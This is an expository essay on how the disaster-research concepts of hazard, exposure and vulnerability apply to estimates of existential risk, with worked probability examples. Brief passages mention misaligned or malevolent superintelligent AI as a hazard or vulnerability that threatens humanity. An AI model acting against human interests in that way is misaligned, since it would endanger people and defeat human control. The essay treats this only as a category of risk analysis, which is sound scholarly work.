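# Hazard, Exposure and Vulnerability in Existential Risk Estimates

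## What hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean

Existential risk is the probability that humanity goes extinct, or permanently loses most of its long-term potential, within a stated period. People who estimate it usually assign a probability to each possible cause, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Disaster researchers, who study earthquakes, floods and storms, instead distinguish between the harmful event (the hazard), the people and things it can reach (exposure), and how easily those people and things are harmed (vulnerability).

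The sentence "nuclear war is an existential risk" shows the difference. A nuclear war is an event that has some probability of happening and, if it happens, some probability of permanently ending humanity's prospects. The sentence doesn't include either probability. Someone who expects a nuclear war to kill everybody can accept it, and so can someone who expects many survivors to rebuild within a few centuries but allows a small chance of something worse.

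Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research written for forecasters, notes that popular media call nuclear war and climate change "risks", whereas risk scholars keep the word for possible bad outcomes. Writers on existential risk use it both ways. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) measures a risk partly by its probability, but he also calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk, because some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. He adds that nuclear war poses an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure humankind would survive it. On that reading, calling nuclear war an existential risk means only that human survival is not certain. It is clearer to call the war a hazard and to keep "existential risk" for the probability of the catastrophe.

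### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom sorts dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). Existential catastrophes are both global and terminal. They would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes them more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

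Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three reasons not to define existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so at most early extinction could count. Evolution into a different species would end *Homo sapiens* without necessarily being a loss. And the definition would exclude a war or pandemic that reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, if advanced technology never returns. Some researchers still use the narrower meaning. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent review, uses "existential risk" only for scenarios that relate to extinction, which makes the term interchangeable with "extinction risk" there. A probability of extinction should be no higher than a probability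 of existential catastrophe for the same period, so readers comparing published figures need to check which probability each one gives.

A collapse that humanity recovers from is not an existential catastrophe, however many people it kills. Ord excludes "new dark ages" for this reason. Bostrom classes a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

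The same war, with the same number of dead in its first year, could therefore be an existential catastrophe in one history and not in another, depending on what happens over the following centuries. People living just after it might be unable to tell which. Greaves makes this point about a worldwide totalitarian takeover, since nobody at the time could know for certain whether it was permanent. Recovery from a collapse would depend on conditions that have little to do with the weapons. Bostrom mentions whether earlier generations have used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals, and whether enough technical knowledge survives. Disaster research has terms for these features of the world that the war strikes.

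### An earthquake in a village

Cooke illustrates the vocabulary with an earthquake that strikes a village.

The **hazard** is the earthquake. A seismologist can describe it by how hard the ground shakes and how often shaking that strong occurs in the region. The description would be the same if the valley had no people or buildings.

**Exposure** is the presence of the villagers, their houses and their animals where the ground shakes. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference page on UN agencies' terms, similarly defines it as the situation of people, infrastructure, housing, production capacities and other tangible human assets in hazard-prone areas. A herder who spends the summer in another valley is not exposed that summer, even if his house is badly built.

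**Vulnerability** is how easily the exposed people and things are harmed. Cooke's village is vulnerable because its buildings are poorly constructed and it has no warning system. Vulnerability is only meaningful for a given severity of the hazard, because a house that survives a mild tremor may fall in a strong one. To compare two houses fairly, we have to assume the same shaking for both.

**Capacity** is the means people have to cope, such as villagers' experience of past earthquakes, useful tools and the skill to use them. **Response** is what they do when the earthquake comes, such as organising relief. Response can also make things worse, as when rescuers climb onto unstable rubble, which may bring it down on the people beneath.

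Imagining a change to one of these at a time helps tell them apart. If the village moves to firmer ground, its exposure changes. If it stays and the villagers rebuild their walls, its vulnerability changes. Neither step alters how often the ground shakes. Cooke concedes that the categories overlap. Suppose the earthquake destroys the only granary and famine follows. The villagers starve because they depended on a single store (a vulnerability) and perhaps also because no relief arrived (a failure of response). Cooke calls a sequence like this a cascading disaster.

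A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. If severe earthquakes had struck a hundred similar villages and the inhabitants had permanently abandoned thirty of them, a reasonable estimate of the probability of abandonment given a severe earthquake would be 30%.

For existential risk, the corresponding quantity is P(X|H), the probability of existential catastrophe (X) given that a specified hazard (H) occurs. Bostrom's remark about nuclear war amounts to saying that this probability is above zero. Its size depends on who and what the war reaches, how fragile they are, and what the survivors manage to do.

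### From the 1979 meeting to the risk triangle

Disaster researchers did not always agree on what these words meant. In July 1979 the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) brought scientists and planners to Geneva, partly to settle the definitions. UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* describes the confusion. In the office's earlier studies, "vulnerability" had meant the probability of the hazard multiplied by the probability of damage, which is more or less the whole risk. E. M. Fournier d'Albe of UNESCO, who worked on earthquakes, used the word for only one part of that risk, the proportion of value that a given earthquake would destroy.

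The experts proposed definitions close to Fournier d'Albe's. "Natural hazard" meant the probability that a potentially damaging phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period. "Vulnerability" was the degree of loss at a given magnitude, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). "Elements at risk" were the people, buildings, services and economic activities in the area, which later researchers call exposure. "Specific risk" was the expected degree of loss, and multiplying it by the elements at risk gave the "risk", an expected number of deaths or amount of damage.

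An annex to the report has the mathematics. Let x be the magnitude of the event, p(x) the probability density of that magnitude over the period, and α(x) the degree of damage it does. Then, treating the strength of the buildings as known:

specific risk = ∫ α(x) p(x) dx

For practical use, the annex replaces the integral with a sum over a few bands of magnitude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village of 1,000 people faces at most one earthquake in fifty years. A moderate earthquake has a probability of 0.30 and would kill 1% of the villagers, and a severe one has a probability of 0.05 and would kill 20%. The specific risk is 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.013, or 13 expected deaths. The moderate earthquake is six times as likely as the severe one but accounts for only 3 of the 13 deaths. If stronger walls halved the death rate in a severe earthquake, expected deaths would fall to 8,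 even though the earthquakes would be just as likely and just as strong.

The experts of 1979 used "hazard" for a probability, whereas most researchers now use it for the event or process. They also defined "risk" as an expected loss, which adds up the losses from small and large disasters. Existential risk is instead the probability of crossing one threshold, so a war that kills a billion people without crossing it adds nothing to that risk.

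The annex treats vulnerability as a property of structures that engineers can measure, and does not explain why people live in weak houses. Blaikie, Wisner and colleagues took up that question in 1994 with the Pressure and Release model. As Cooke summarises it, vulnerability develops in three stages. *Root causes* are large and often distant forces, such as economic systems, political processes and ideologies, that shape who holds resources and power. *Dynamic pressures* are the more specific conditions that follow from them. *Unsafe conditions* are the form vulnerability takes where the hazard strikes. In the village, the root cause might be a pattern of landownership that left poor families without good land. The dynamic pressure might be rapid settlement on the hillsides with no building inspection, and the unsafe condition a heavy roof on a weak wall. The earthquake and this history put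 pressure on the villagers from opposite sides. Releasing the pressure means addressing the root cause and the dynamic pressure too, because better walls change only the unsafe condition.

The model widens the range of things a government might do. It also requires more evidence, since a claim that an old land law caused a particular house to collapse needs support for every step between the two. Cooke notes that the model's creators had "natural" disasters in mind, as opposed to technological disasters, global catastrophes or deliberate attacks. It is safe to assume that landownership does not cause earthquakes, but rivalry between states could both start a nuclear war and prevent them from helping each other afterwards.

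Another influential scheme, Crichton's risk triangle, came from the insurance industry. Its three sides are hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Pluchino, Biondo and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Methodology for Epidemic Risk Assessment of COVID-19 outbreak*, explain that risk exists only where all three coincide. An insurer, for example, would receive no flood claims from a flood plain without insured houses or from a street of fragile houses on a dry hill.

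Pluchino and colleagues applied the triangle to Italy's twenty regions. They calculated a risk index by multiplying the spread of the virus (hazard), population size (exposure) and the tendency of infected people to fall ill or die (vulnerability). Friuli and Valle d'Aosta had a high hazard score but a low score for exposure and vulnerability combined, while Campania had a low hazard score and a high combined score. Ranking these regions by hazard alone would have put them in the wrong order. The full index correlated at 0.97 or above with total cases, total deaths and intensive-care occupancy. Part of this correlation must come from population size, which raises both the index and the totals, although Pluchino and colleagues report weaker correlations for population alone.

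### Where the boundaries lie

Researchers largely agree that risk has several factors, but they agree much less about where one factor ends and the next begins. The placement of exposure has changed the most. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, has twice changed how it arranges these factors.

| Framework | Exposure | Coping and response |
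|---|---|---|
| UNDRO, 1979 | Separate, as "elements at risk" | Part of "resistance", which controls vulnerability |
| Pressure and Release | No separate factor | Within vulnerability |
| Crichton's triangle | Separate | No separate side |
| IPCC, fourth assessment | Within vulnerability | Adaptive capacity within vulnerability |
| IPCC, fifth assessment | Separate | Capacity within vulnerability |
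| IPCC, sixth assessment | Separate | Response added as a source of risk |

In the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007), vulnerability depended on how much climate change a system is exposed to, how sensitive it is, and how well it can adapt. A coastal town therefore became more vulnerable as the sea rose, even if nothing about the town had changed. The fifth assessment treated hazard, exposure and vulnerability as separate components, much as disaster researchers did, so the rising sea counted as part of the hazard and the town's vulnerability did not change. The sixth added response, because measures against climate change can also do harm. For example, a sea wall may fail or push water towards neighbouring areas.

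Flood research uses these terms no more consistently. In *A Review of Flood Risk Assessment Frameworks*, Tabasi, Fereshtehpour and Roghani (2025) found broad agreement about hazard and exposure but considerable difficulty with vulnerability. Their own framework defines vulnerability as exposure plus susceptibility (the fragility of what is exposed) minus resilience. The meaning of "hazard" is also less settled than they suggest, since they cite a technical usage in which it means the expected annual flood damage in money, which the experts of 1979 called risk.

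Usage still varies despite official standards. In February 2017 the UN General Assembly adopted a common vocabulary, the *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* of UNDRR, the current UN disaster office, but sources treat capacity differently. UNDRR's *What is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction?* groups it with vulnerability in one dimension of disaster risk, while Cooke lists it as a separate factor. Pluchino and colleagues include the density of health care in the hazard score.

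None of these arrangements is wrong in itself. The same village on a fault line can count as highly exposed in one framework and highly vulnerable in another. But multiplying a vulnerability score that already includes exposure by exposure again counts exposure twice. Keeping the two separate is also practical because different actions change them. Moving people reduces exposure, while rebuilding their houses reduces vulnerability. Tabasi and colleagues reply in effect that a city cannot easily move, so flood managers may as well treat exposure as constant. That seems reasonable for a city, but less so for hazards that do not yet exist, because people can still decide how much of the world those hazards will be able to reach.

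### Why disaster researchers say there are no natural disasters

Disaster researchers often say that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. *Some definitions and concepts*, a short text on disaster terminology, gives the usual argument. Hazards can be natural, but a disaster results from a hazard's impact on a society, and the size of that impact depends on how vulnerable the society is. That vulnerability comes from physical, social, economic, cultural, political and even psychological factors, which change constantly. So even a disaster that starts with a natural hazard, such as an earthquake, is partly human-made.

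The claim that disasters are not purely natural is partly a matter of words. It depends on using "disaster" for the harm and "hazard" for the physical event, such as an earthquake's shaking, and ordinary speech often doesn't separate the two. Greaves observes that when people speak of the Boxing Day Tsunami, they naturally count the deaths as part of the event. A tsunami in that sense is no more purely natural than the disaster is. But the claim also has a substantive part, which is that the same hazard would have caused different harm in a different society. Where that is true, people can do more to reduce the harm than wait for the hazard or try to prevent it.

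The saying does not imply that the severity of the hazard is unimportant, or that the victims are to blame for their vulnerability, which the Pressure and Release model traces to forces largely outside their control. Nor does it imply that better preparation could have prevented every disaster. The mathematics of 1979 is useful here. In the annex to the UNDRO report, damage is zero below some magnitude x₀, rises between x₀ and a higher magnitude x₁, and is total above x₁. The specific risk then has two parts:

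specific risk = ∫ α(x) p(x) dx (from x₀ to x₁) + P(x > x₁)

In the first part, vulnerability matters at every magnitude. The second part is the probability of an event beyond x₁, because everything exposed to such an event is lost. Stronger construction can raise x₁, but for some hazards no construction would be enough. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that tips space into a lower-energy state, which would certainly wipe out the human species. For such a hazard, the probability of the event equals the probability of the catastrophe.

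Cooke goes too far in writing that an asteroid can threaten humanity only because societies rely on vulnerable systems. That is plausible for an asteroid of moderate size, which might do most of its damage through failed harvests and broken trade. It is much less plausible for one 10 to 15 kilometres across, the size Bostrom gives for the asteroid or comet that scientists link to the extinction of the dinosaurs. Cooke also claims that the outcome usually depends more on vulnerability than on the hazard. This may well be true of the floods and earthquakes from which the field learned its lessons, but most of humanity survived nearly all of those without difficulty. All-out nuclear war falls between these extremes. Bostrom thinks humanity could survive one, and if he is right, it belongs on the rising part of the curve, where food stocks, shelter and the survivors' ability to rebuild affect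 the result.

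## How the three terms were applied to existential risk

Liu, Lauta and Maas applied the disaster researchers' terms to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), written from the perspective of law and policy. They complain that existential risk researchers look mainly for single, dramatic events that could end humanity, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and then for ways to prevent each one. They accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid, but think more routes lead to it. On the slower, "boring" routes, institutions fail, ecosystems decline, or societies come to depend so heavily on a few systems that a modest shock makes them collapse.

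Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They define a hazard as an external source of peril, and a vulnerability as a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes humanity more likely to succumb. Exposure, which they call the interface, is the number, scope and nature of the points where hazard and vulnerability meet. If somebody engineered a pathogen to destroy wheat, the pathogen would be the hazard, and the world's reliance on a few similar varieties of wheat would be the vulnerability. The exposure would be the fields, seed shipments and trade routes through which the pathogen could reach the crop.

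UN agencies define exposure differently, as the people and assets in a hazard-prone area. A surveyor could count those people and assets, but an interface is a relation between two other things, and it is harder to say where it begins and ends.

### Four classes of vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures into four classes by how they came about. Ontological ones come with being human and living on Earth. Passive vulnerabilities exist because people failed to act, and active ones are careless by-products of what people did. Intentional ones exist because somebody wants them. Passive, active and intentional vulnerabilities correspond to the legal concepts of omission, negligence and intention. For exposure, "indirect" and "direct" replace passive and active. Both arise from arrangements people made for some other purpose, but indirect exposure involves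 more complicated interactions with other systems.

| Class | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human bodies need frequent supplies of food, water and air | Humanity lives on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive, or indirect | Nobody has deployed a defence against asteroids | Fishing fleets take more than the seas can replace |
| Active, or direct | Centralised electricity grids could fail in a solar flare | Enthusiasts send messages to possible alien civilisations |
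| Intentional | Intelligence services leave known flaws in infrastructure software unrepaired | States keep nuclear weapons for deterrence |

The passive and active vulnerabilities divide further into built, institutional and cultural ones. The missing asteroid defence is a built vulnerability. The lack of public investment in foods that people could produce during a volcanic winter is institutional, and the public's habit of dismissing disaster scenarios as science fiction is cultural. Liu and colleagues also distinguish society's exposure from nature's. Overfishing and deforestation may do most people little direct harm at first, but they damage an environment that everybody needs.

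The classes are meant to show where law and policy can help. For example, a government can fund an asteroid defence but cannot change the human need for air. Liu and colleagues are less consistent about the intentional class. They first write that governance becomes more relevant with each step down their list, which ends with that class, but later suggest that setting the ontological and intentional classes apart lets people concentrate on the most tractable problems. The later suggestion seems closer to the truth, because a government that wants its nuclear weapons will resist a treaty that would take them away.

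People can also have good reasons for accepting exposure. After Hurricane Katrina, some commentators argued that abandoning New Orleans was the most reasonable course. The US government instead spent billions of dollars rebuilding it, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues don't blame the residents of such cities, who stay for reasons of culture, history, identity or economy. They argue that societies often make such decisions on grounds other than survival, and they think the same is true at every level of government.

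### Where the word "existential" belongs

Liu and colleagues begin with the usual expression from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They then produce three variants by attaching "existential" to one factor at a time:

existential risk = **existential hazard** × vulnerability × exposure

existential risk = hazard × **existential vulnerability** × exposure

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × **existential exposure**

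In the first variant, the hazard is severe enough to cause an existential catastrophe by itself, while in the other two it can be minor. For example, if the whole world depended on one variety of wheat, an ordinary fungus might cause a catastrophe that would otherwise take an engineered pathogen. If every settlement on Earth had daily flights to every other, a virus that would once have died out in one valley could reach everybody.

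According to a note in the paper, the expression shows how several variables relate and is not a mathematically valid equation. Cooke likewise says that nobody should plug numbers into it. "Existential" therefore marks the factor that contributes most to the risk and has no value that one could multiply.

These variants lead to the paper's main claim, that existential hazards are sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. Liu and colleagues still argue that a vulnerability needs an external trigger to become a catastrophe, though the trigger may be an insignificant event, or many small ones that nobody notices. Cooke, however, writes that a highly connected system can change suddenly, and sometimes catastrophically, through its own internal behaviour.

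Support for "not necessary" comes from historians of collapsed civilisations. Liu and colleagues quote Niall Ferguson, who compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that looks stable until one more grain brings it down. Ronald Wright writes that civilisations fall suddenly because making full demand on their ecologies leaves them very vulnerable to natural fluctuations. Those collapses were local, and humanity survived them all. Liu and colleagues reply that formerly isolated civilisations have since merged into one, so the factors that once ended individual societies could now end the merged civilisation.

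That reply makes it easier to believe that a small trigger could cause a worldwide collapse. It gives much less reason to think the collapse would be permanent, and a collapse from which humanity recovers isn't an existential catastrophe. A connected world might also recover faster than an isolated society, since regions that escape the worst can help the others. Liu and colleagues show that researchers shouldn't rule out the indirect routes. They also suggest that these routes may be more probable than the direct ones, but they give no estimate for either.

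If a "sufficient" hazard is one that would cause the catastrophe regardless of the state of the world, very few hazards are sufficient. Liu and colleagues describe a global nuclear war or a pandemic as a "one-hit-KO", but neither would be certain to end humanity's prospects, because the outcome would also depend on vulnerability and exposure.

Liu and colleagues concede that for a small group of enormous hazards, reducing vulnerability or exposure is of little or no use, and people can only deal with the hazard itself. Their examples are the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, and a high-energy physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. Such an experiment could do this by causing vacuum decay, which would change the laws of physics. Human biochemistry works only under a narrow range of physical laws, and the paper lists this dependence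 as an ontological vulnerability. Vulnerability therefore remains a term in the expression even in this case, but it is total and nobody can reduce it.

### Entries that appear under several headings

The paper classifies artificial intelligence as an existential hazard, an intentional vulnerability (a misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI) and an indirect exposure. It classifies nuclear war as a hazard, the readiness of nuclear forces to launch on warning as an intentional vulnerability, and the existence of the weapons as an intentional exposure. It uses high-energy physics as the model of an extreme hazard in one passage, but elsewhere counts it as an exposure of society because people actively decide to run the experiments.

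Some of this repetition is harmless, because one technology can affect existential risk in several ways. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which could help governments stop somebody from engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or reveal the location of nuclear forces whose concealment keeps deterrence stable. These effects have different remedies, so a good classification should record each of them separately rather than under a single entry for "AI".

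Problems arise when the same feature fits two of the terms. The paper's table lists centralised electricity grids as an active vulnerability, yet Liu and colleagues also write that common global infrastructures, such as the internet and energy markets, "might be classified as exposures, rather than vulnerabilities", because they create new interfaces. The choice hardly matters for a checklist, since an analyst would notice the grid either way, but it matters when assigning scores. Suppose an analyst gives a country's grid 4 out of 5 for vulnerability and, for the same reason, 4 out of 5 for exposure, then multiplies the scores to get a risk index of 16. Splitting the grid into independent regions halves both scores, so the index falls to 4, a cut of three quarters from one improvement that ought to halve it.

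Another problem is that many of the listed vulnerabilities make the harmful event more likely, rather than making people easier to harm. The United States has a centralised launch command, fallible early-warning systems and a doctrine of launching on warning. Liu and colleagues count this combination as a vulnerability because it could lead to an accidental nuclear war, but it doesn't determine how many people would starve after the war. The same is true of their entry on people who would like to kill everybody. In the previous section's village example, these entries would correspond to a cause of earthquakes, not to weak walls.

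The label "intentional" also fits some entries badly. A misaligned AI by definition has goals its makers did not intend. Somebody may have built the system on purpose, but "negligence" would be a more natural label for the misalignment.

The typology still works for finding neglected problems, which is its main use. Lara Mani and colleagues (2021) used the idea of existential vulnerabilities to look for places where volcanoes are close to clusters of critical systems, such as shipping lanes and submarine cables. They argued that an eruption much smaller than a supervolcano's could have global effects if it struck one of these "pinch points". An analyst who ranked volcanoes only by eruption size would have missed these places. Sundaram and Mani (2025), reviewing the field in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, call the volcano study particularly influential, though Mani co-wrote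 both.

### Whether everyone is exposed

Exposure is the term that researchers most readily leave out. Sundaram and Mani, summarising Liu and colleagues, give the expression as hazard times vulnerability and omit exposure. They also describe a framework that Arnscheidt and colleagues published in 2025, which has four elements but does not include exposure: hazards, vulnerabilities, the amplification that occurs when those two interact, and latent risk, which becomes active only in certain future conditions, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe.

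One argument for leaving out exposure is that it wouldn't help distinguish one existential risk from another. Exposure is useful for floods because only some people live on the flood plain. A hazard that could end humanity has to reach more or less everybody, so exposure would be the same in every case.

Cooke gives two replies. The first is that the premise is not always true, because people could be kept out of reach of some hazards, for example in refuges on islands. This point is stronger for existential risk than for ordinary disasters. A refuge for 10,000 people would hold about one in 800,000 of the world's population, so it would have almost no effect on the expected number of deaths in a pandemic, but it could prevent extinction. Whether so few people could rebuild a civilisation is a separate question.

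Cooke's second reply concerns hazards that really would reach everybody, such as a malevolent superintelligent AI. Nobody is exposed to such a system before it exists, so he asks what steps took humanity from wholly unexposed to wholly exposed, and where somebody could have intervened. These are good questions, but an analyst could ask all of them under "hazard", because they concern how the hazard comes into being. Liu and colleagues similarly treat the decision to run a physics experiment as exposure.

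Their separation of society from nature answers the objection better. Even if every person is exposed to a hazard, not every crop, fishery, power station or computer network is, and people's survival may depend on those. The hazard may also affect some places more than others. The cooling after a very large volcanic eruption, for example, would be worse in the northern hemisphere. The objection therefore holds for vacuum decay and a few hazards like it, but most others would expose every person without exposing everything that keeps people alive.

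### Critical systems and the vulnerable world

Shahar Avin and colleagues offered another classification in 2018. Sundaram and Mani present it as extending Liu and colleagues' approach, although it appeared about two months earlier. It covers global catastrophes, a wider category that includes disasters from which humanity could recover. Avin and colleagues break each scenario into three parts: the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the harm around the world, and the failure to prevent or mitigate it.

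One example is a major asteroid impact. Nobody has the technology to stop the asteroid (the failure of mitigation), the impact throws up a cloud of dust that spreads around the world (the global spread), and the dust blocks sunlight and disrupts food production (the critical system). These three parts match the disaster researchers' factors only loosely. The fragility of the food system is a vulnerability, and the spread of dust determines who and what is exposed. The missing technology is a lack of capacity, but it also affects the hazard, because deflecting the asteroid would prevent the impact.

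This scheme makes it easier to see what different hazards have in common. A large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war begin very differently, but both could fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight, and much of the damage would then come from failed harvests. An analyst who classifies hazards by which critical system fails would list food for both, and so would see a connection that might be missed if each hazard were classified separately. Like Liu and colleagues' typology, though, the scheme does not by itself indicate how probable any of the failures are.

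Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" uses "vulnerability" in a different sense. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an outline of Bostrom's article, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so devastation in this sense need not be an existential catastrophe. The world is vulnerable partly because states lack the surveillance and policing to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.

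Suppose, as Bostrom does, that anybody could build a nuclear weapon from everyday materials. The world would then be vulnerable in his sense, because somebody would almost certainly use one. If the police could stop every would-be bomber, that vulnerability would be gone, but cities would be just as vulnerable in the disaster researchers' sense, because they would burn as easily as before. Large food reserves would reduce vulnerability only in the disaster researchers' sense, because they would help people survive the attacks without making any attack less likely.

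Bostrom's vulnerability thus mainly concerns how likely the harmful event is to occur, while disaster researchers use the term for what happens once it has. The two senses overlap, since a society robust enough to keep its losses below Bostrom's threshold would not be vulnerable in his sense either. But a claim that "reducing vulnerability" is the best way to protect humanity could be an argument for more policing or for more grain stores, depending on the sense. Liu and colleagues' typology includes both kinds. Launch-on-warning and people who want to kill everybody are much closer to Bostrom's sense, while the lack of alternative foods is a vulnerability in the disaster researchers' sense.

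### The UN study of 302 hazards

The UN disaster office took up the subject in 2023 with the International Science Council (ISC) and two research institutes. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked which known hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They defined a global catastrophe roughly as the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible.

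They started from a catalogue of 302 hazards compiled by UNDRR and the ISC, including floods, pesticides, infectious diseases and armed conflict. They reviewed the literature and surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR, using 254 of the responses. They also consulted experts online, once before the survey and once after. They began with hazards partly because most writing on existential risk does so, and partly because they thought one has to know the hazard before identifying the matching exposures and vulnerabilities.

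The selection depended on agreement among the respondents. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict said it could escalate, so its agreement score was 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 people in favour and 39 against. Stauffer and colleagues excluded any hazard with fewer than five responses and took the ten with the highest agreement:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
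- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and the nuclear winter they could cause
- substances that emit harmful radiation
- disruption of infrastructure
- hazards of the Internet of Things (networked devices)
- international armed conflict
- environmental degradation from conflict

Respondents also named climate change and AI, which had no entries of their own in the catalogue. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as processes that can create or amplify other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. This is tidier than listing AI under three headings, because readers can see what AI would do to each factor.

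The list is weaker evidence than its origin might suggest, because an agreement score measures how far respondents concur and doesn't measure how bad or how likely the outcome would be. A hazard with five responses, all in favour, would score 100%, while one with sixty in favour and ten against would score 86%. This may help explain some surprising entries. Stauffer and colleagues describe harmful algal blooms as a cause of illness, dead fish and economic losses that could grow into "a major environmental crisis", which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. Asteroids, a standard example in writing on extinction, are missing from the ten. Stauffer and colleagues do say that the ten are not exhaustive and are in no order of importance.

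The agreement scores also cover only hazards, although the study was looking for hazards that would escalate "once paired with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures". A respondent who said that infrastructure disruption could escalate must have assumed something about how much people depend on electricity and how quickly engineers could restore it, and another respondent may have assumed something different. The survey did ask how escalation might happen, but the scores don't include those answers, so they can't show whether two people who disagreed about flash floods had different views of the floods or of the societies they strike.

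Stauffer and colleagues list ten characteristics that these hazards tend to share, and the list also mixes hazard and society. Some, such as exponential growth, describe the hazard, but others, such as the ability to bypass established response and recovery capacity, describe the society it affects. An outbreak that bypasses this capacity in a country with few hospitals may not do so in a country with many.

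UNDRR and the ISC have since revised the catalogue. In June 2025, their *From heatwaves to cyber threats* announced an edition with 282 hazards and more emphasis on how hazards occur together, spread across systems and amplify one another. Stauffer and colleagues had hoped that their findings on climate change and AI would inform the update.

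## How a conditional probability contains exposure and vulnerability

Liu and colleagues meant their expression only to show how hazard, vulnerability and exposure relate. Asteroid researchers use one that looks almost the same, and they put numbers into it. Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (2017), in *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, define risk as an expected loss:

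R = P × ψ × V(S)

P is the probability of the impact, ψ is the exposed population, and V(S) is the fraction of that population that dies when the blast, heat and other effects have severity S. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of deaths.

### Expected deaths from an asteroid

In one simulation, an asteroid 200 metres across hits London at 20 kilometres per second and kills about 8.8 million people. The metropolitan area has 13.9 million inhabitants, so V, the fraction killed, is roughly 0.63. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid of this size with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting London (an invented probability). Expected deaths would be 0.001 × 13,900,000 × 0.63, or about 8,760. Halving the probability, the exposed population or the fraction killed would halve the result.

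To estimate V, Rumpf and colleagues model seven effects of an impact, including wind, heat, air pressure and tsunamis. Adding up the fractions that each effect would kill would count some people more than once, so they multiply the chances of surviving each one. If wind would kill 40% of people and heat 20%, the fraction surviving both would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and V would be 0.52 rather than 0.60. This assumes that people who survive the wind are no more likely than others to survive the heat. That is doubtful, since a building gives some protection from both, and the method overstates V where wind survivors are more likely to survive the heat.

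Exposure can greatly change how many people a hazard kills. The same asteroid would kill about 7.6 million people if it struck the shore at Rio de Janeiro, but about 30,000 if it struck the sea 100 kilometres to the south. Astronomers rate asteroids on the Torino and Palermo scales, which use impact energy as a proxy for severity. If the date and probability of impact were the same, these two impacts would get the same rating on either scale, although the first would kill about 250 times as many people.

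A smaller asteroid, 50 metres across, would kill about 2.8 million people in London. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth roughly once in 850 years, compared with once in 40,000 years for the 200-metre ones. If all of them landed on London, the smaller ones would kill about 3,300 people a year on average and the larger ones about 220, so somebody trying to minimise expected deaths should worry more about the smaller ones. But neither size would come close to ending humanity through blast and heat, so neither figure is much use for estimating existential risk.

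### Crossing a threshold

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives a more general definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981. They treat risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability p and a consequence d. Expected loss and existential risk are two different sums over that set:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ

existential risk = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ

In the lower sum, xᵢ is 1 if scenario i includes an existential catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of how many people die.

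TU Delft warns that an expected loss doesn't show whether the danger comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones. Engineers therefore often plot the probability of exceeding each number of deaths. The high-fatality end of that curve comes closer to existential risk, but it isn't the same thing, because the number of deaths doesn't determine whether the survivors recover.

Consider the refuge for 10,000 people again, with invented numbers. A pandemic has a 1% chance per century of killing everybody outside the refuge, and otherwise does no harm. In a world of 8 billion people, expected deaths without a refuge are 80 million. Suppose the refuge would keep its inhabitants alive in half of the cases where everybody else died. Expected deaths would then fall by 50, to 79,999,950, and the probability of extinction would fall from 1% to 0.5%. If the survivors had an even chance of ever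 rebuilding civilisation, the probability of existential catastrophe would be 0.75%.

In the product R = P × ψ × V, every exposed person adds the same amount to the risk, so the formula would leave out nearly all of this. At the other extreme, keeping half of humanity out of a hazard's reach would halve expected deaths, but it might reduce the probability of existential catastrophe almost to zero, because four billion people with intact farms and power stations could probably carry on.

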